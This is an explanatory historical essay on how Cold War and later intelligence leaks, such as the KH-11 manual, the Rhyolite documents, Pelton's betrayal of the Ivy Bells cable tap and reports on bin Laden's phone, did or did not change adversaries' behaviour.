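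Both groups may have been right, because they were concerned with different information. The existing treaty mainly limited the number of missile launchers, and a satellite can count silos whether their doors are open or shut. But Jones had told Covault that the open doors were giving the United States its first view of the warheads on missiles aimed at American cities, and a Soviet crew could hide those warheads by closing the doors before a KH-11 pass. Mobility was therefore only part of the problem, because some of what analysts wanted to see was easy to cover even at a fixed site.

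According to Perry, the Soviets were building about 150 structures that looked like missile silos, which they said were launch control centres. American satellites could count the structures but could not show what was inside once the doors were on. Perry thought the Soviets were unlikely to install missiles there secretly while American coverage was regular, but he believed they could do it quickly during a gap in coverage.

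The treaty gave little protection against this kind of hiding because it banned deliberate concealment only where that would impede verification of the treaty's own terms. Harris added that the OMEGA system had been running before the signing in May 1972, so the Soviets could treat its practices as permitted. He feared that negotiators would increasingly choose limits that satellites could verify, even if other features of the weapons mattered more. A government that judged its satellites only by whether they could verify such a treaty might then miss most of the damage from a leak.

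### Did Moscow still need confirmation?

In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, an analyst at a naval intelligence centre, took three KH-11 photographs from a colleague's desk and sent them to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. They showed a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier under construction in a Black Sea shipyard. At his trial for espionage in October 1985 the defence argued that Moscow learned nothing from the pictures that it did not already know from the manual it had bought from Kampiles.

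One of the prosecution's lawyers acknowledged that the 1976 manual "describes the system as it is operating today". The CIA's deputy director for science and technology, Richard Hineman, agreed that the manual contained everything a reader could learn from the photographs about the satellite's capabilities. But the manual was finished before the satellite flew, so it described planned performance. Hineman argued that the Soviets could not have been sure of the actual performance without "confirming evidence" such as Morison's photographs.

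This is a reasonable argument in principle, since stolen papers may be a plant and satellites often fall short of their designers' hopes. How much the doubt matters depends on the price of the countermeasure. If p is the buyer's estimate of the probability that the manual is accurate, hiding something is worthwhile when

p × (value of keeping it secret) > (cost of hiding it)

Suppose a secret is worth 10 units to the buyer. If hiding it takes effort equal to 1 unit, such as driving a truck into a shed, the buyer should act whenever the chance that the manual is accurate exceeds 10 per cent. If hiding it takes 8 units, because workers must put a roof over a shipyard, the buyer should wait until that chance passes 80 per cent. Confirmation that the manual is accurate therefore has little effect on easy countermeasures, but it may determine whether the buyer takes laborious ones.

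By 1984, however, Moscow had plenty of confirmation. US forces left behind a series of KH-11 photographs after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, and Iranian students published them in a magazine sold on the streets. In December 1981 *Aviation Week* printed a picture of Ramenskoye airfield near Moscow. Hineman confirmed in court that a KH-11 had taken it that November and conceded that these earlier pictures could have given the Soviets much the same confirmation as Morison's.

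He still thought the Soviets might benefit from learning that the system was working in 1984 and that the Americans often pointed it at slow-moving projects like the carrier. Those facts were new, but it is hard to see how the Soviets could use them, since they could not move a half-built carrier out of the shipyard each time the satellite passed.

The Soviets had other grounds for confidence in the manual. By Kampiles's account, Zavali paid him at their last meeting, on 4 March, nine days after he had handed over the first section, so the GRU had some time to examine it. According to the *Proceedings* article, Soviet ground stations could probably establish whether the manual was genuine. The United States then prosecuted Kampiles in open court, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, both of which would have been strange if the manual had been a harmless fake. Morison's trial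 also produced official statements that the satellite had turned out as planned and was still operating in the same way, which confirmed the manual more clearly than anything in his photographs.

Hineman's argument is also hard to reconcile with what officials said in 1978. If the Soviets began moving weapons within nine months of buying the manual, they acted before either set of photographs was published. They evidently didn't need pictures to justify the cheap countermeasures, though they may have held back on more expensive ones.

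The KH-11 could still photograph an important mobile weapon in the open long after the Soviet Union bought the satellite's manual in 1978. One of the published photographs, an image of Ramenskoye taken more than three and a half years after the sale, shows a new Blackjack bomber standing outside. An aircraft is easy to move, and by then Moscow knew what the KH-11 was. Perhaps the warning did not reach the airfield, or the Soviets did not mind the Americans seeing the bomber. One photograph cannot show how often this happened, especially since photographs that show nothing of interest do not get leaked.

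## Did the betrayal of signals satellites lead the Soviet Union to encrypt missile telemetry?

The betrayal of the satellites probably came too late to have started the encryption. The United States found the first evidence of encrypted Soviet telemetry in 1974, and Christopher Boyce and Andrew Daulton Lee did not begin selling documents about the satellites until April 1975. The Soviet Union encrypted more of its telemetry in 1978 and still more in the 1980s. The stolen documents may have contributed to that increase, but other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

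### What telemetry reveals

Engineers depend on telemetry because they rarely get a test missile back in one piece. Sensors on the missile measure tank pressure, temperature, valve positions, fuel flow and acceleration, according to *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a history written for the NSA. The missile sends these readings on many channels at once, and an eavesdropper has to work out which channel carries which reading, partly from the shape of each trace. The level in an unused tank stays flat, a heater switching on makes a step, and a battery running down makes a slope. A sudden drop in acceleration shows where one stage of the missile burns out and the next takes over.

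From these readings an analyst can estimate throw-weight, the weight of the warheads and associated equipment that the missile can deliver. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on the missile reads thrust divided by mass, so the reading rises as the fuel burns away. If a stage burns fuel at a steady rate q for a time t, and the acceleration rises from a₀ to a₁, the mass left at the end is

m = qt / (a₁/a₀ − 1)

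In a made-up example, a last stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second for 120 seconds, or 12,000 kilograms in total. If its acceleration triples in that time, the stage and its load weigh 12,000 / (3 − 1) = 6,000 kilograms at the end. Subtracting an estimate for the empty stage gives the throw-weight. Without the fuel flow, the analyst would know only that the mass had fallen to a third, which could be true of a small missile or a large one.

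The loss mattered to arms control because SALT II was to limit the missiles themselves as well as the number of launchers. The treaty would let a country modify existing types of missile but restrict new types, and the distinction rested largely on range and payload. Satellite photographs could be used to count silos but not to measure the weight of the missiles inside them. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a partly declassified internal NSA history, calls telemetry "critical to verification".

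### Listening from the ground and from orbit

American stations in Turkey were collecting Soviet telemetry by 1956, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. In 1958 the CIA opened a station in Iran, and a station on Shemya Island in Alaska began recording signals from re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A second site in Iran, opened in 1964, was much closer than other American stations to the main test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

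Distance mattered because a station on the ground cannot hear a missile until it rises above the horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves, the missile's height h at that moment is roughly

h = d²/2R

where d is the distance from the station to the missile and R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. A station 1,000 kilometres away hears nothing until the missile is about 80 kilometres up. At 2,000 kilometres, the missile has to climb more than 300 kilometres, by which time much of the powered flight may be over.

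The Rhyolite satellites, first launched in 1970, avoided this problem. They stayed about 22,000 miles above Asia and picked up telemetry as missiles climbed into space and delivered dummy warheads to the far end of the range. Soviet crews could hide equipment when a camera satellite passed over, but they could not time a test to avoid the Rhyolite satellites, which never dropped below the horizon. To keep the telemetry secret, they had to change the signal or stop sending it.

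### Boyce, Lee and Prime

Boyce was a clerk at TRW, the California company that developed Rhyolite for the CIA. He worked in a vault, handling coded messages between the plant and CIA headquarters. He and Lee, a boyhood friend, sold documents to the KGB in Mexico City and Vienna from April 1975 to December 1976. Lindsey (1979) reported in the *New York Times* article *Soviet Spies Got Data on Satellites Intended for Monitoring Arms Pact* that they had sold technical specifications and operating characteristics for Rhyolite and for Argus, which he described as another working satellite system. He based his account of the sales on transcripts of the two men's debriefings.

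Officials kept the Rhyolite documents out of the men's trials in 1977. The only document prosecutors discussed in court concerned Pyramider, a never-built satellite for relaying messages from spies. The public learned about the Rhyolite documents in April 1979, more than two years after the last sale. Until then, anyone outside government who wondered why Moscow was encrypting telemetry lacked an important piece of evidence.

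Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence service, spied for the KGB. Late in his career he had access to some of the most sensitive material the British and Americans shared, but he was out of touch with the KGB at the time. He resigned in 1977 and apparently did not report to the KGB again until 1980. The KGB did not provide an interrogator who understood the subject until 1981. British and American officials at first thought the damage was very severe. After comparing the dates of their losses with the dates of his contacts, they concluded that much of the information had come from other sources and that Prime had known little about many of the most important matters.

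Prime's disclosures in 1980 and 1981 came too late to explain encryption in the 1970s. His earlier reports could in principle have prompted it, but censors have removed the names of the methods he might have exposed, and no public evidence connects him with telemetry.

### The dates

The main events are these:

- In 1974 the United States first intercepted evidence that the Soviet Union could encrypt telemetry. Johnson adds that the Soviets always did so selectively, on some missile programmes and not others.
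- From April 1975 to December 1976 Boyce and Lee sold their documents.
- About six months after the two men's arrest, or around the middle of 1977, Soviet missiles began sending coded telemetry, according to Lindsey.
- At some point the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed compliance with their arms agreements. The Soviets then stopped encrypting until "the most recent tests", according to officials quoted by Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an article in *Aviation Week* that gives no date for the complaint or the pause.
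- On 29 July and 21 December 1978, and again in April 1979, the Soviets tested the SS-18, their largest missile, with part of its telemetry in code. The dates come from Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, a *Washington Post* report.
- In early 1979 the United States lost its listening stations in Iran, and in June the two countries signed SALT II.
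- By 1984 Soviet encryption was hiding data from tests of three newer missiles, the SS-24, the SS-25 and the submarine-launched SS-N-20.

These accounts give different dates for the start of encryption. Officials told Kaiser that the Soviets left their telemetry uncoded until July 1978, a year after Lindsey's date and about four years after Johnson's. Johnson's account deserves the most weight because he had the NSA's files and was writing for colleagues rather than voters. But he writes cautiously of evidence of an encryption "capability" in 1974, and censors have deleted the names of the missiles.

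The reported pause may explain why at least two of the dates differ. If the Soviets encrypted a few tests starting in 1974, stopped when the Americans complained and resumed in July 1978, an official who knew only about the later tests could have thought the practice was new. Johnson also writes that the Soviets first encrypted re-entry data in 1978, which fits what Kaiser heard about the SS-18.

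The Americans may also have missed some encrypted tests. Their operations in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975, after the United States imposed an arms embargo on the country, according to The Space Review. That gap covers most of the period in which Boyce and Lee were selling documents.

### Why the Soviets encrypted more in 1978

Timing alone does not rule out the spies as a cause of the later increase. Boyce and Lee made their first sale 39 months before the SS-18 test of July 1978. That may have been long enough to design an encryption device, fit it to an existing missile and prepare it for flight. Lindsey, who had read the debriefings, wrote that it was not known whether the encoding was related to the discovery of the satellites.

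But if the Soviets were responding to the leak about Rhyolite, they seem to have encrypted the wrong part of the flight. Kaiser's officials described the coded SS-18 data as information from the re-entry vehicle. American stations, ships and aircraft in the North Pacific had been recording signals from that end of the range for years, so the Soviets did not need a stolen document to know that those signals might be intercepted. Rhyolite's advantage over ground stations was that it could also pick up signals from the first minutes after launch, and a response to the satellite should have covered those minutes too. This evidence is not conclusive, because other officials told the *New York Times* that the Soviets had coded "much of" the missile's telemetry in July.

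Kaiser's sources suggested a motive specific to the missile being tested. The July and December tests involved a version of the SS-18 with a single large warhead, and one source said the Soviets had been having trouble with it. Engineers with a faulty warhead might well want to hide the data from their rivals, whether or not they had heard of Rhyolite.

Moscow may also have learned how valuable the data were from American complaints. A US weapons expert told Robinson that the Soviets had been looking for ways to deny telemetry since they discovered how much the United States depended on it. He did not explain how they had discovered this. They could have learned it from the stolen documents or from American negotiators. Burt (1979) reported in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* that, after the December 1978 test, the Carter administration told Moscow that the coding was an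 example of what the new treaty would forbid. In effect, the administration was telling the Soviets that the Americans wanted the coded channels and could not read them.

The NSA worried about the encryption but opposed letting negotiators discuss specifics, because this would reveal what American receivers could pick up. A similar dispute had already arisen in the SALT II talks over missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The Soviets said that satellites could recognise the silos of such missiles by a domed antenna. The American negotiator, Ralph Earle, replied that the United States had seen the Soviets launch these missiles from places without the antenna. His reply set off an argument in Washington about how much intelligence negotiators could reveal. Johnson writes that the encryption problem eventually became so urgent that negotiators had to raise it despite the NSA's opposition.

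Complaints about encryption cannot explain why it began, because they could only come after it had started. They may have encouraged Moscow to continue by showing that encryption had bargaining value. But after the one complaint with a reported result, Moscow encrypted less, at least for a while.

Ordinary military secrecy is the best explanation for the start of encryption. Any country would want to keep test data on a new weapon from its main rival, and the programme-by-programme use of encryption is consistent with designers adding the equipment as they developed new missiles. The heavier encryption of the 1980s also involved newer missiles. But this explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any pattern of encryption. The Soviets might have started encrypting for ordinary reasons and then encrypted more because of what Boyce and Lee had sold them.

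Aerospace experts told Lindsey that someone who knew the satellites' specifications could also send them false data. In one respect, this would have been a better use of the stolen documents than encryption, because the Americans could see at once that a signal was encrypted but might have believed a false one. There is no public evidence that the Soviets did this, but American designers may not have looked for it. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, complained in 1985 that the designers had built their systems without asking what the Soviets would do once they found out about them.

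### A recorder on a parachute

Robinson's article of 16 April 1979 described a countermeasure that went further than encryption. Officials told him that the Soviet Union was developing a "tape bucket", a capsule that would record telemetry on board the missile. After a stage finished, the missile would eject the capsule with the data for that part of the flight, and the capsule would come down by parachute with a beacon to aid recovery. The re-entry vehicle would carry its own recording and land by parachute in the target area. If engineers relied on recordings alone, satellites and ground stations would have no telemetry signal to intercept.

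The officials thought the Soviets might already have tested the device on an intercontinental missile. They also said that a test used about 50 channels of telemetry and that the Soviets encrypted theirs with a one-time code, which uses each key only once and is nearly impossible to break.

The sources were anonymous officials, and they spoke during a fight over whether the Senate should approve SALT II. Critics of the treaty wanted to show that the Soviets could cheat undetected, and a recorder that the draft text did not specifically ban helped their case. The technical details were also uncertain. Kaiser wrote six weeks later that a test used more than 1,000 channels, while a conservative journalist, John Lofton, asked the White House about a test in which the Soviets had encoded 29 of 31 channels. They may have been counting different things, such as radio links and the separate measurements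 carried on them.

A recorder would have had drawbacks for the Soviets too. Ground controllers use telemetry during a flight to decide whether to destroy a missile that has gone off course, but they could read a recording only after recovering it. If the missile broke up, they might lose the recording of what went wrong. Engineers would therefore have had good reason to keep transmitting at least some data, even if the recorder worked.

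The article appeared soon after the Iranian revolution had forced the CIA out of its two listening stations. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had led the Defense Intelligence Agency and now opposed the treaty, said the stations had kept a 24-hour watch on Soviet tests and alerted satellites and aircraft elsewhere. He considered losing them worse than the sale of the KH-11 manual. The administration hoped to use U-2 aircraft instead, but they could not stay in the air all day or carry tons of equipment. Officials had planned to fly them from Pakistan, but Washington had just cut off aid to that country over its nuclear programme.

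No spy or leak had closed the Iranian stations. Their loss makes the effect of encryption harder to measure, because American analysts would have received less telemetry in 1979 even if the Soviets had encrypted none of it. The loss also left the United States more dependent on satellites whose specifications the KGB had bought.

### How the treaties limited encryption

The Soviets had a legal reason not to encrypt all their telemetry. In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification by national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring systems. The agreement did not define the term, and Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, thinks the negotiators probably left it vague on purpose. The vagueness let each country protect its methods,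 but it also left unclear whether encrypting telemetry was a violation.

The SALT II text left each country free to choose how it transmitted telemetry, including by encryption, but forbade deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". The Soviets could therefore encrypt some channels but not others, and the text did not list which. American officials conceded that data on a missile's accuracy had no bearing on the treaty's limits. One of them also told Robinson that the United States had a secret way to measure accuracy without telemetry, so losing that data mattered little. But range, throw-weight and launch weight would all be hard to determine without data on fuel flow.

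The two governments could still disagree about what "impedes" meant in a given test. After the SS-18 test of April 1979, Carter administration officials said they did not mind the coding because the missile was an old type, and the Soviets had accepted a ban where it mattered, on new and modified missiles. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how the United States could be sure the missile was old if its telemetry was in code. The officials answered that they could identify a familiar missile with American sensors even when some of the data were hidden. This was plausible for a missile the United States had watched many times, but less so if the Soviets had quietly modified it.

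The wording also made a violation hard to prove, as a later exchange in the commission showed. According to a secret 1984 American report described in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985), the United States normally had no other source for the encrypted data from the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. When American officials protested about a test of the SS-25, a Soviet official denied concealing anything and added that his country had no strict obligation to follow SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The Soviets then asked which information the Americans were unable to collect, but the Americans refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of their receivers.

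The Soviet request was self-serving, but it exposed a flaw in the rule. Whether encryption impeded verification depended on what the United States could learn by other means, which it was unwilling to disclose. The Soviets could therefore always claim that they had not known which data mattered.

The START treaty of 1991 largely avoided this problem by limiting encryption and requiring each country to give the other magnetic tapes of the telemetry broadcast during certain missile tests. American officials no longer had to reveal what a satellite had picked up in order to obtain the data. The recipient could check the tapes against its own intercepts without disclosing how much it had intercepted.

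New START, which came into force in 2011, kept a smaller telemetry exchange, covering up to five test launches a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the exchange stopped that year. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending both the duty to exchange telemetry and its ban on concealment that impedes national technical means.

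## Why did the Soviet Union wait before removing a cable tap it had been told about?

Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, told the KGB in January 1980 about an American tap on a Soviet naval cable, but the first reported sign of a Soviet response came in 1981. Removing the tap should have been much easier than keeping telemetry from American satellites, which required fitting new equipment to Soviet missiles. It would have taken only a ship, some divers and a fair idea of where to look. The most likely explanation for the delay is that Pelton gave a poor position for the tap and the KGB was slow to question him properly. There is much less support for the idea that Moscow left the tap in place to protect him or to feed the Americans false messages.

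### Tape recorders on the seabed

The cable ran under the Sea of Okhotsk, from the naval base at Petropavlovsk on the Kamchatka peninsula to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Vladivostok. According to The National Interest's *How a U.S. Nuclear Submarine Tapped Russian Undersea Cables*, the Soviet Union regarded the sea as its own waters and guarded it with anti-submarine obstacles and listening devices. The Soviets therefore saw little risk of eavesdropping and sent much of the traffic unencrypted, according to the engineering website Hackaday. Their confidence had some basis, because anyone with a good antenna can intercept radio from a distance, but an enemy had to enter a guarded sea and find a line five inches thick to tap this cable. Encrypting a busy cable would also have meant installing cipher machines at both ends and changing their keys regularly.

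The US Navy found the cable in the early 1970s, in an operation code-named Ivy Bells. The Navy used the USS *Halibut*, a former missile submarine with skids for resting on the seabed and a chamber for deep-sea divers. Soviet signs on the shore warning fishing boats to keep away from the cable helped the crew find it.

*On Operation Ivy Bells* (Milan, 2015) quotes a description of the equipment from *Blind Man's Bluff*, a 1998 book on submarine espionage by Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew. The first tap was about three feet long and held a tape recorder and a battery. A connector wrapped around the cable and worked by induction. The changing current in the wires produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a weak copy of the signal in a coil outside. The tap therefore caused no fault for the Soviets to investigate. A later version was nearly 20 feet long, weighed about six tons, ran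 on a form of nuclear power and could record dozens of lines. According to Hackaday, the tap would break away and sink if the Soviets raised the cable for repairs.

Submarines had to return for the tapes, but sources disagree about how often. According to Hackaday, a submarine visited once a month, while the passage that Milan quotes says *Halibut* planted the large tap one year and retrieved it the next. Yearly trips are more plausible because each visit risked detection, although the same passage mentions a recording capacity of only weeks. *Pelton's 'Top-Secret' Intelligence Not So Secret*, a *Boston Globe* report (Kaplan and Robinson, 1986), cites sources who said the device sent its recordings to a satellite. That is doubtful, because Pelton acknowledged at his trial that his disclosures might have endangered men who had to travel to and from the device.

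Tapes that were weeks or months old could show how the fleet was organised and what its officers told each other when they thought nobody was listening, but they were too old to warn of an attack. Storing recordings in the device also made a seizure more damaging, because whoever took it got everything it had recorded since the last visit.

### What Moscow knew, and when

In 1975, long before Pelton sold the secret of the Okhotsk tap, the *New York Times* reported that American submarines could plug into Soviet communication cables on the ocean floor. The tap stayed in place for about six years after that article.

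Pelton told the Soviets which sea the tap was in. On 14 January 1980 he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and arranged to come the next evening, after dark. Instead he called again at 2:32 the next afternoon and walked in minutes later, and the FBI photographed only his back. He showed the duty officer, a KGB colonel named Vitaly Yurchenko, an NSA personnel form and began to describe the tap. Yurchenko gave him $500 and smuggled him out disguised as a Soviet workman. The best source on Pelton's case is the volume of Johnson's secret history that covers 1981 to 1989. According to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*, a declassification appeal for that volume was decided between October 2023 and September 2024.

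*The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered* reports that in 1981 American satellites showed Soviet warships and a salvage ship anchored over the cable. The U.S. Navy sent another submarine, the USS *Parche*, whose divers could not find the tap.

If the ships arrived in 1981, the Soviets took between eleven and a half and twenty-three and a half months to adapt. Both figures may be too high. The Soviets could have moved sensitive messages off the cable within days of Pelton's visit, and the Americans would have learned of it only when they next played the tapes. They could also have sent a lone survey ship to look for the tap in 1980, which would have attracted less notice than a group of warships.

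### Five explanations for the delay

Pelton probably did not know exactly where the tap was. He worked on Soviet ciphers at the end of his career, and the mark he made on a map for the FBI in 1985 was well off. But the Soviets knew their own cable's route, so they only had to search along it. If the route was 1,000 kilometres long, a ship towing a sonar at two knots, or about 90 kilometres a day, would finish in 11 days. Storms and false echoes could stretch that to a season. If a repair ship had lifted the cable instead, the tap would have dropped off and the crew might have reported that nothing was wrong. A vague position can therefore explain a fairly long search, but is unlikely to explain a two-year delay unless the Soviets also started late.

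Poor questioning may explain why the Soviet Union started late. Yurchenko could not follow the technical details Pelton gave him, and the KGB officers who debriefed Pelton in Vienna later in 1980 had no training in codes. This evidence is good because it comes from NSA records, but it is more relevant to what Pelton revealed about ciphers than to the tap, since an officer could ask where the tap was without understanding codes. The KGB's much better interrogator did not meet Pelton until 1983, after the tap had gone, so the earlier questioning must have been good enough to find it.

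Sea ice is a plausible reason for the delay. Ice covers much of the Sea of Okhotsk in winter and would have hindered any search in the first months after Pelton's visit, but it would not have stopped one in the summer of 1980. If the Vienna meeting took place late that year, the navy might sensibly have waited for the following summer, which would leave little delay to explain. This is an inference from the climate, and no Soviet record supports it. The salvage ship shows that the job needed special equipment, but not that the navy had trouble getting it.

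The KGB may also have wanted to protect Pelton, because it planned to keep meeting him. But the Soviets then anchored a group of warships over the tap, where American satellites could see them, while he was still in contact with them. The risk to him turned out to be small. The NSA drew up its first list of people who might have betrayed the operation only in 1985, after Yurchenko had defected and described his visitor, and that list had 954 names. The FBI did not find Pelton until four years after the Soviets removed the tap.

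The least supported explanation is that Moscow left the tap in place to send false messages. To do this, Moscow would have had to brief officers at both ends of the cable and keep up a convincing flow of routine traffic, without knowing when a submarine would next collect the tapes. There is no public evidence that it tried.

### The larger loss

The tap was probably not the most valuable thing Pelton sold. Johnson calls him the most damaging spy in American codebreaking since the 1940s and writes that he told the Soviets everything he knew about an NSA "attack". Censors have removed the description of it, but given Pelton's job, it was almost certainly the attack on Soviet ciphers. Johnson, who had seen the damage assessment, rates the loss far above anything the Soviets got from Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed American agents. As a historian employed by the NSA, he might be expected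 to rank codebreaking above agents, and what Ames sold led to KGB executions. Still, his ranking suggests why the tap may not have been Moscow's first concern in 1980. Changing a cipher would also draw much less attention than sending warships to a known spot.

### The quarrel over publication

After Pelton's arrest, the *Washington Post* and the government argued for six months about whether the paper could print what he had already told Moscow. Pelton's lawyer had made the code name public at a hearing on 27 November 1985 by asking an FBI agent about Ivy Bells. On 5 December the *Post*'s editor, Benjamin Bradlee, met General Odom of the NSA to discuss a story by Bob Woodward. Bradlee argued that the story could do no harm because the Soviets knew about the tap. Odom replied that they did not know many aspects of the operation. Bradlee handed over a summary of earlier press reports, starting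 with the one from 1975, and agreed to wait.

The *Post* planned to run the story on 4 May 1986 but postponed it when the CIA's director, William Casey, protested. On 10 May President Reagan called the publisher, Katharine Graham, asked for cuts and warned her that the Justice Department might prosecute. NBC broadcast a more general report on 19 May, and Casey asked the department to consider charges against the network. Two days later the *Post* printed *Eavesdropping System Betrayed* (Woodward and Tyler, 1986), with some details left out. Bradlee said he believed the Russians knew those details too, but was not absolutely sure.

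Kaplan and Robinson thought the government was contradicting itself. Prosecutors were telling a jury that Pelton had destroyed a successful programme, while officials in Washington warned that even speculation about it might tell the Soviets something new. Tyler and Woodward (1986) report in *Super-Secret Work Revealed* that the prosecution then surprised intelligence specialists by how much it disclosed in open court.

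Both official positions could have been true. Hackaday reports that American submarines also tapped other Soviet lines. If Soviet officials thought the Okhotsk tap was the only one, a detailed article might have prompted them to inspect their other cables. But the 1975 article had already given them reason to do so, and by 1986 Soviet engineers had the device itself to study. Jeffrey Richelson told the Associated Press that the Soviets already knew what NBC had reported. He guessed that Casey was trying to deter others from publishing more.

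### The tunnel the KGB left alone

In an earlier case, the Soviet Union did delay to protect a source. In the mid-1950s the CIA and the British secret service dug a tunnel from West Berlin to tap Soviet military cables in the east. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, had told the KGB about the plan before the digging began. To protect him, the KGB let the Americans and British record from May 1955 until April 1956. Heavy rain then damaged the cables, which gave Soviet troops an excuse to dig and pretend to find the tunnel by chance.

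The KGB had more to lose from exposing Blake, its source in Berlin, than from exposing Pelton. Blake was a serving officer who could go on supplying secrets for years, and few people had known about the tunnel at the planning stage, so an early discovery would have cast suspicion on him. Pelton had already left the NSA and could sell only what he remembered. Once he had described the tap, the KGB stood to lose some further interviews with him but no new documents.

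By waiting, the KGB kept Blake free for about five more years, until the British caught him in 1961, but it let the tap collect nearly a year of real Soviet military traffic. Historians have found little sign that the KGB sent false messages through the cables, which would have required sharing the secret with many more people. Most of the secrets the KGB gave up to protect its own agent belonged to the army, which might have chosen differently.

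### Typewriters in Moscow

In 1983 the United States was the target of Soviet surveillance. That year an allied government told the NSA that it had found Soviet bugs in the teleprinters at its own Moscow embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official history of the American response, dates the warning to August. The NSA assumed that the KGB had also bugged machines at the American embassy, but did not know which ones.

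The NSA decided to replace nearly all the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow. It kept the reason secret because the KGB could switch bugs off by remote control, and the NSA feared that the KGB might interfere with a search. Reagan approved the plan, code-named GUNMAN, in February 1984. The new equipment left for Moscow in May, and the ambassador told his staff that it was an upgrade. After the Soviets cut the power to the lift, NSA employees carried tons of machinery up and down the embassy stairs. On 23 July, a technician in Maryland who was X-raying the old machines found a bug inside an electric typewriter. The bug sensed the movement of magnets as a secretary typed and radioed the result to a listening post in short bursts.

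The Americans had almost missed the bugs because they concentrated on cipher machines and communications equipment. They added typewriters as an afterthought and replaced only 50 of about 250. They eventually found 16 bugs, all in typewriters. By Maneki's count, only six of those were in the first shipment home (Johnson says ten), so several others stayed in use in Moscow and Leningrad for at least two months after the swap. In 1978, inspectors had found a strange antenna in an embassy chimney and a technician had X-rayed some typewriters. He found no bugs because he checked only the power supply and motor, and the bugs of that period ran on batteries.

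Secrecy let the NSA take apart intact bugs and use what it learned to warn other embassies and allied governments. Meanwhile, diplomats kept typing on bugged machines as the KGB added more. Four of the 16 bugged typewriters reached Moscow in January 1984, five months after the warning. The embassy could have switched to handwriting for its most sensitive drafts, as a later ambassador did, but a sudden change of habit might have alerted the KGB.

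The Americans took about nine months to get from the warning to the first replacements, even though they were working inside their own embassy with the president's approval and a 100-day deadline for the swap. The Soviet navy had to find one object on the floor of a partly frozen sea, using directions from a man who had probably never been there. The difficulty of that search could explain a delay of one or two years without any deliberate ploy.

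## Did press reports lead terrorists and governments to abandon monitored communications?

In some cases they did. In 1986, four days after President Reagan described Libyan cables on television, Libya ordered some of its posts abroad to stop sending enciphered messages. Al-Qaeda reportedly closed an internal network after a news story in 2007. The evidence is much weaker for the most famous example, Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. The lag can be very short, because anyone who suspects a phone can stop using it the same day, whereas the Soviet navy had to search the seabed to remove a cable tap. But it is often hard to establish that a press report caused the change, because other alarming events tended to happen in the same week.

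### Bin Laden's satellite phone

In December 2005 President George W. Bush told reporters that bin Laden had changed his behaviour after a leak revealed how the United States was tracking him through his phone. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Bush's spokesman traced the claim to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001. The commission had written that al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using one means of communication "almost immediately" after the same newspaper printed leaked information.

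The reporter, Martin Sieff, replied that the president should fire his fact-checkers. His article mentioned the phone only in its 22nd paragraph, where he wrote that bin Laden kept in touch with the world by computer and satellite phone, according to WNYC Studios. The main dates are these:

- In 1996 the press first reported that bin Laden used a satellite phone. The information came from the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, according to the journalism review CJR.
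- In 1997 bin Laden himself told a CNN correspondent about the phone.
- On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.
- On 17 August the *Washington Post* paraphrased Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA counterterrorism official. He said he was aware of intercepted messages in which bin Laden's associates took credit for the bombings.
- On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan.
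- On 21 August Sieff's article appeared. Bin Laden stopped using the phone that day, according to the *Post* reporter Glenn Kessler, whose chronology appears in Truthdig's *Bush on Bin Laden’s Satellite Phone*.
- On 7 September the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the United States had intercepted bin Laden's calls and obtained his voiceprint. Kessler, in an article reposted by Daily Kos (2005), says no newspaper had reported this before.

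If Glenn Kessler's date is right, Sieff's article can hardly have been the cause. The missiles had hit bin Laden's camp the night before it appeared. When the paper went on sale in Washington that morning, it was already afternoon in Afghanistan, so he would have had to hear within hours about one line deep in an American newspaper. That line contained only what he had already told CNN.

CIA officials instead blamed the *Post* story of 17 August, because a former counterterrorism official had spoken on the record in it. They gave this account to Ronald Kessler, who reported it in The Washington Times (2018) after a White House spokeswoman repeated Bush's claim. According to Kessler, bin Laden and his people stopped using their phones within a few days of the story. The missiles landed three days after it appeared, so either the story or the strikes could explain the timing. The officials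 believed that bin Laden would have kept using the phone after the strikes if the story had not appeared, but Kessler cites no al-Qaeda message or prisoner's statement to support that belief.

Bin Laden already knew that satellite phones were risky. Bergen (2018), in *Sarah Sanders is wrong. Bin Laden was wary of satellite phones*, recalls that an associate of bin Laden's told him this in early 1997, when Bergen was arranging the CNN interview. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also followed the killing of the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996 by a Russian missile that homed in on his satellite phone. Bergen concludes that the American missile strikes are the more likely reason bin Laden stopped using his phone. But his evidence also shows that bin Laden kept using it despite knowing the general risk, until something in August 1998 seems to have changed his mind. The phone stayed in use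 for more than two years after Dudayev's death, and the NSA had recordings of bin Laden talking to his mother.

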